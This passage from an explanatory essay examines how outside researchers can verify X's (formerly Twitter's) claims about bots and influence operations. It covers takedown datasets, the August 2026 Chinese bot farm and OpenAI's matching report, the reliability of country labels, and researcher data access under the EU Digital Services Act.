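Twitter argued that outsiders who counted bots without these signals were bound to make mistakes. In *Bot or not* (2020), which Social Media Today credits to the executives Yoel Roth and Nick Pickles, the company called tools such as Botometer "extremely limited" because they relied on human judgements of public information. An account with no photograph might belong to a dissident, one with a long number in its name might have been given that name by Twitter, and somebody who posts 100 times a day about the Super Bowl may just love football. Twitter wrote that it used hundreds of signals itself.

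This is a fair objection to scoring accounts one at a time, as the false positives researchers later found in Botometer's results suggest, but a weaker one to comparing accounts with one another. None of Twitter's innocent examples would explain the Star Wars botnet, which Twitter left alone until outsiders reported it, even though Twitter could see the accounts' logins.

The argument returned in 2022, when Elon Musk was trying to get out of buying Twitter and disputed its estimate that fewer than 5% of accounts were fake or spam. Yang and Menczer, who had worked on Botometer, responded in Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022). They accepted that outsiders were at a disadvantage because they couldn't see accounts' internet addresses and phone numbers. But they pointed out that Twitter itself acknowledged the true number could be higher, and that the answer depended on whether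 people were counting bots, spammers or fake personas, which are overlapping categories. They also thought the overall percentage mattered little to users, because automated accounts were much more common in conversations about cryptocurrency than in those about cats.

Nobody outside the company could check Twitter's 5% figure, because that would have required a random sample of the accounts Twitter had counted and the private signals its reviewers had used to judge them.

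Twitter's figures for removals were just as hard to check. *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* (2022) cites a statement by Parag Agrawal, then Twitter's chief executive, that the company suspended over half a million accounts a day before they affected the platform. That is more than four times the 120,000 daily registrations that Cola and colleagues had conservatively estimated in 2020. Only Twitter had the records to explain the difference. It may have stopped most of these accounts within seconds, before the researchers' program could find them. Registrations may also have grown in two years, or the total may have included old accounts.

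### The takedown datasets

For a few years Twitter let outsiders examine some of its work. In 2018 it began publishing takedown datasets, which contained the posts and account details of networks it had removed as information operations. By 2022 it was sharing such datasets through the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium, a group of outside researchers it had approved.

The datasets gave researchers lists of accounts that someone with access to login data had judged to be connected, which they could not have produced themselves. Many of the detectors described above were tested on these lists. But the login data was not included, so researchers could check whether a network's posts were consistent with Twitter's attribution but not whether the technical evidence supported it. The datasets also contained only accounts that Twitter had decided to remove, so researchers could not calculate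 how many connected accounts it had missed.

The Stanford Internet Observatory did much of this outside analysis. According to DiResta, it published more than 70 studies of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, covering several platforms. The operators included governments, militaries, political parties, public relations firms and contractors linked to the Pentagon. The researchers examined whom the accounts impersonated, how they coordinated and whether anyone paid attention.

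Outside researchers could also look for related activity on other platforms. Twitter could see every login to Twitter but not what the same people did elsewhere. When the observatory studied the six networks that had commented on the 2022 midterm elections, it found a few related Iranian accounts on Reddit that endorsed left-wing candidates in local races. DiResta writes that such evidence sometimes supported a platform's description of a network and sometimes did not.

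Twitter gave the consortium those six datasets on 26 October 2022, the day before Musk completed the purchase. Stanford and DFRLab published their analysis on 1 November. Roth, still at the company, promoted it, and Musk reposted Roth's message.

Cooperation ended within months. DiResta blames congressional investigators and others who portrayed contact between platforms, researchers and officials as a censorship conspiracy, and attributes the observatory's closure to political pressure. DiResta helped run one of the projects they attacked and so is not a neutral witness. Outsiders could still see some of the consequences. Stanford's researchers found dozens of accounts, including 81 linked to China, still active on X after Meta had identified them as parts of influence operations.

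### What outsiders can still collect

Twitter also ended free access to its API in 2023. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) lists X's high fees among the changes that have left researchers short of data.

The fees most hinder methods that need a great many accounts. Echeverria and Zhou, for example, needed a huge random sample to find the Star Wars bots because they didn't know what they were looking for. A researcher who already has one suspicious account can still open its profile, read its posts, note its country label and look for similar accounts by hand.

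Programs can also scrape public pages, copying them without using the API, but X's terms of service prohibited this. Some teams have large archives of their own. The study of Chinese-language spam used almost two years of posts from X's Japanese stream, and Clemson University has a system that keeps data from accounts X later suspends.

Unequal access also makes findings harder to check. In Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, L. K. Seiling, who coordinates a German project that tracks data requests, warns that even approved researchers have no guarantee of good data. According to the same article, colleagues often can't reproduce what a researcher got from an API.

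### The 200,000 accounts of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, X announced that its safety team had found a bot farm of roughly 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. DiResta calls this X's first public takedown in years. Two hundred of the accounts had posted about AI and energy in ways that X thought "could manipulate a legitimate debate". Their posts blamed data centres for higher electricity bills and strain on the grid, and their cartoons showed the centres' owners getting rich while families paid.

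X published a few of the posts but no list of accounts. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that X also gave no details of the ties to China, no figures for reach and no description of what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. An outsider can't tell whether the 200 accounts, 0.1% of the farm, were a dedicated campaign or a small job for a spam business.

Nearly three months earlier, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) had described a campaign, which it named "Data Center Bandwagon", by a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (2026) reports that illustrations in X's examples had also appeared in OpenAI's report.

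OpenAI had a different kind of private evidence, because it could read what the operators had typed. The operators wrote their requests in Simplified Chinese and asked for comments and comic strips in English. They used VPNs, since OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. They also asked for code to automate logins on several social media platforms, and had ChatGPT edit their work reports, which discussed how to build believable accounts and avoid detection.

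OpenAI concluded that the operators were likely a team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. Work reports are much better evidence of an employer than a login is, because the employees describe their own jobs. But OpenAI did not name the company or publish the work reports in full, so outsiders can't check this conclusion either. OpenAI's report also covered a second campaign, whose operators used terms typical of Chinese police work. Even with this kind of access, OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to.

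Darren Linvill of Clemson then checked X's announcement from outside the company. According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, Linvill noticed an unusual hashtag, #capacityauction, in the screenshots X had published and searched for it in Clemson's archive of suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 accounts, none of which had received engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

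Linvill told Business Insider that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers". The evidence does not quite show this, because people can read a post without reacting to it, but accounts that X suspended after two or three posts had little chance of finding readers. The search also covered only accounts that had used one hashtag, so as many as 141 of the 200 might have reached more people. OpenAI independently found no evidence that the campaign spread beyond its own accounts. In June, Linvill had told NPR that the Clemson team "haven't found much" Chinese activity on data centres (Michigan Public, *The theory taking the rich by storm*, 2026).

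X seems to have suspended at least these 59 accounts in January, seven months before it told the public about them, so its enforcement had worked well and the threat it described in August was largely over.

The shared images and hashtag are good evidence that OpenAI, X and Linvill were looking at the same campaign. They support applying OpenAI's attribution to the accounts that posted this material, but not to the whole farm. If a seller had made all 200,000 accounts, the technology company could have been one customer among many. The claim that the accounts formed a single Chinese farm rests entirely on records that X has not released.

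DiResta complains that politicians were already inflating 200 accounts to 200,000 and claiming that they had manufactured opposition to data centres. TNW cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points from February and March. Ninety posts from January that people ignored can't explain that increase.

Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. This applies to both OpenAI and X, whose owner also has an AI company. It doesn't make their findings false, and OpenAI reported that the campaign had failed. But it is a good reason to want the account list, so that someone without that interest can count the posts.

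### Country labels as evidence of location

In November 2025, X introduced country labels for accounts, which it calculates from logins that outsiders cannot see. Travel or a VPN can make a label wrong.

Whether such errors matter depends on how a researcher uses the labels. If X wrongly placed one in 1,000 genuine American accounts in China, there would be 50,000 mistakes among 50 million American accounts. A researcher who searched for accounts that claim to be American but have a Chinese label would then find mostly real Americans, unless Chinese operators ran a very large number of accounts.

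A researcher may already have 130 suspicious accounts found in some other way, as Clemson did with Green Cicada. At the same error rate, we would expect 0.13 wrong labels among them. Eight of the accounts had data that pointed to China, far too many for independent mistakes to explain.

The mistakes may not be independent, however. If eight accounts connect through the same VPN server, X could give all of them the same wrong location. Researchers could not then rely on the shared label to locate the operator, but it would still be some evidence that the accounts had something in common.

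The note that an account connected through the "China Android App" is a separate clue. It describes the software rather than the connection, so a VPN would not necessarily change it. But someone who installed the app in Shanghai and moved to Sydney might keep the same version.

The people who run the accounts can also see the labels. If an account that claims to be Texan is labeled as based in China, its operator can switch VPN servers until the label changes, or abandon the account. The labels will therefore probably expose fewer careful operators over time, and a label that matches an account's claimed location is poor evidence that the claim is true.

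### Access under European law

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. Under paragraph 12, researchers who study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, can ask a large platform for data that is already public. Under paragraph 4, researchers vetted by national regulators can request data that is not public.

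On 5 December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the law. The decision covered X's blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers. Tech Policy Press' *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* lists four failures in how X treated researchers: it defined eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, limited how much data researchers could have and for how long, and banned independent data collection in its terms.

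The decision also clarified who can apply for public data. According to Tech Policy Press's *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, platforms may not reject people only because they lack a university post or live outside the EU, as X had done with foreign applicants. An American team can therefore qualify if its research concerns risks in Europe.

Seiling's project had tracked 46 applications across all platforms. X had rejected 11 of the 23 it received, while TikTok had approved 11 of 13. Seiling thinks the true rejection rate is higher because researchers report their cases voluntarily. Voluntary reporting could also make the rate look too high, since people who have been turned down have more reason to complain.

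Some researchers have gone to court to get data from X. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered the company to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, quota-free API access to public data until 30 June so that it could study risks around the Hungarian elections. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, call the ruling consequential, but it gave access to one organisation for a little over four months.

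The fine may lead to a broader change. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for complying with the decision (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised to screen applications faster, provide public data for free and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping it. It has until mid-January 2027 to do this and must then submit an independent audit. The European Board for Digital Services, which represents the national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted it anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

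X and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the December decision. On 24 September, the US government announced that it had applied to support them (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). Its objections concern the Commission's power over American companies and how the Commission treats Musk as a provider of the service, not researchers' access to data. The next day, a Commission spokesperson promised to defend the decision (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). If the court annulled the decision, Article 40 would still apply, but the Commission would lose the ruling that led X to make its promises.

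Free public data would make it practical again to search for botnets across large numbers of accounts, at least for research on European risks, but it would not include login addresses or devices. Only the new route for vetted researchers could provide those. The Commission adopted its detailed rules in July 2025, and national regulators had received 49 applications across all platforms by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable* (2026). An applicant seeking a botnet's logins would also have to connect the botnet to a systemic risk in the EU, which would be difficult for accounts that posted about American electricity bills.
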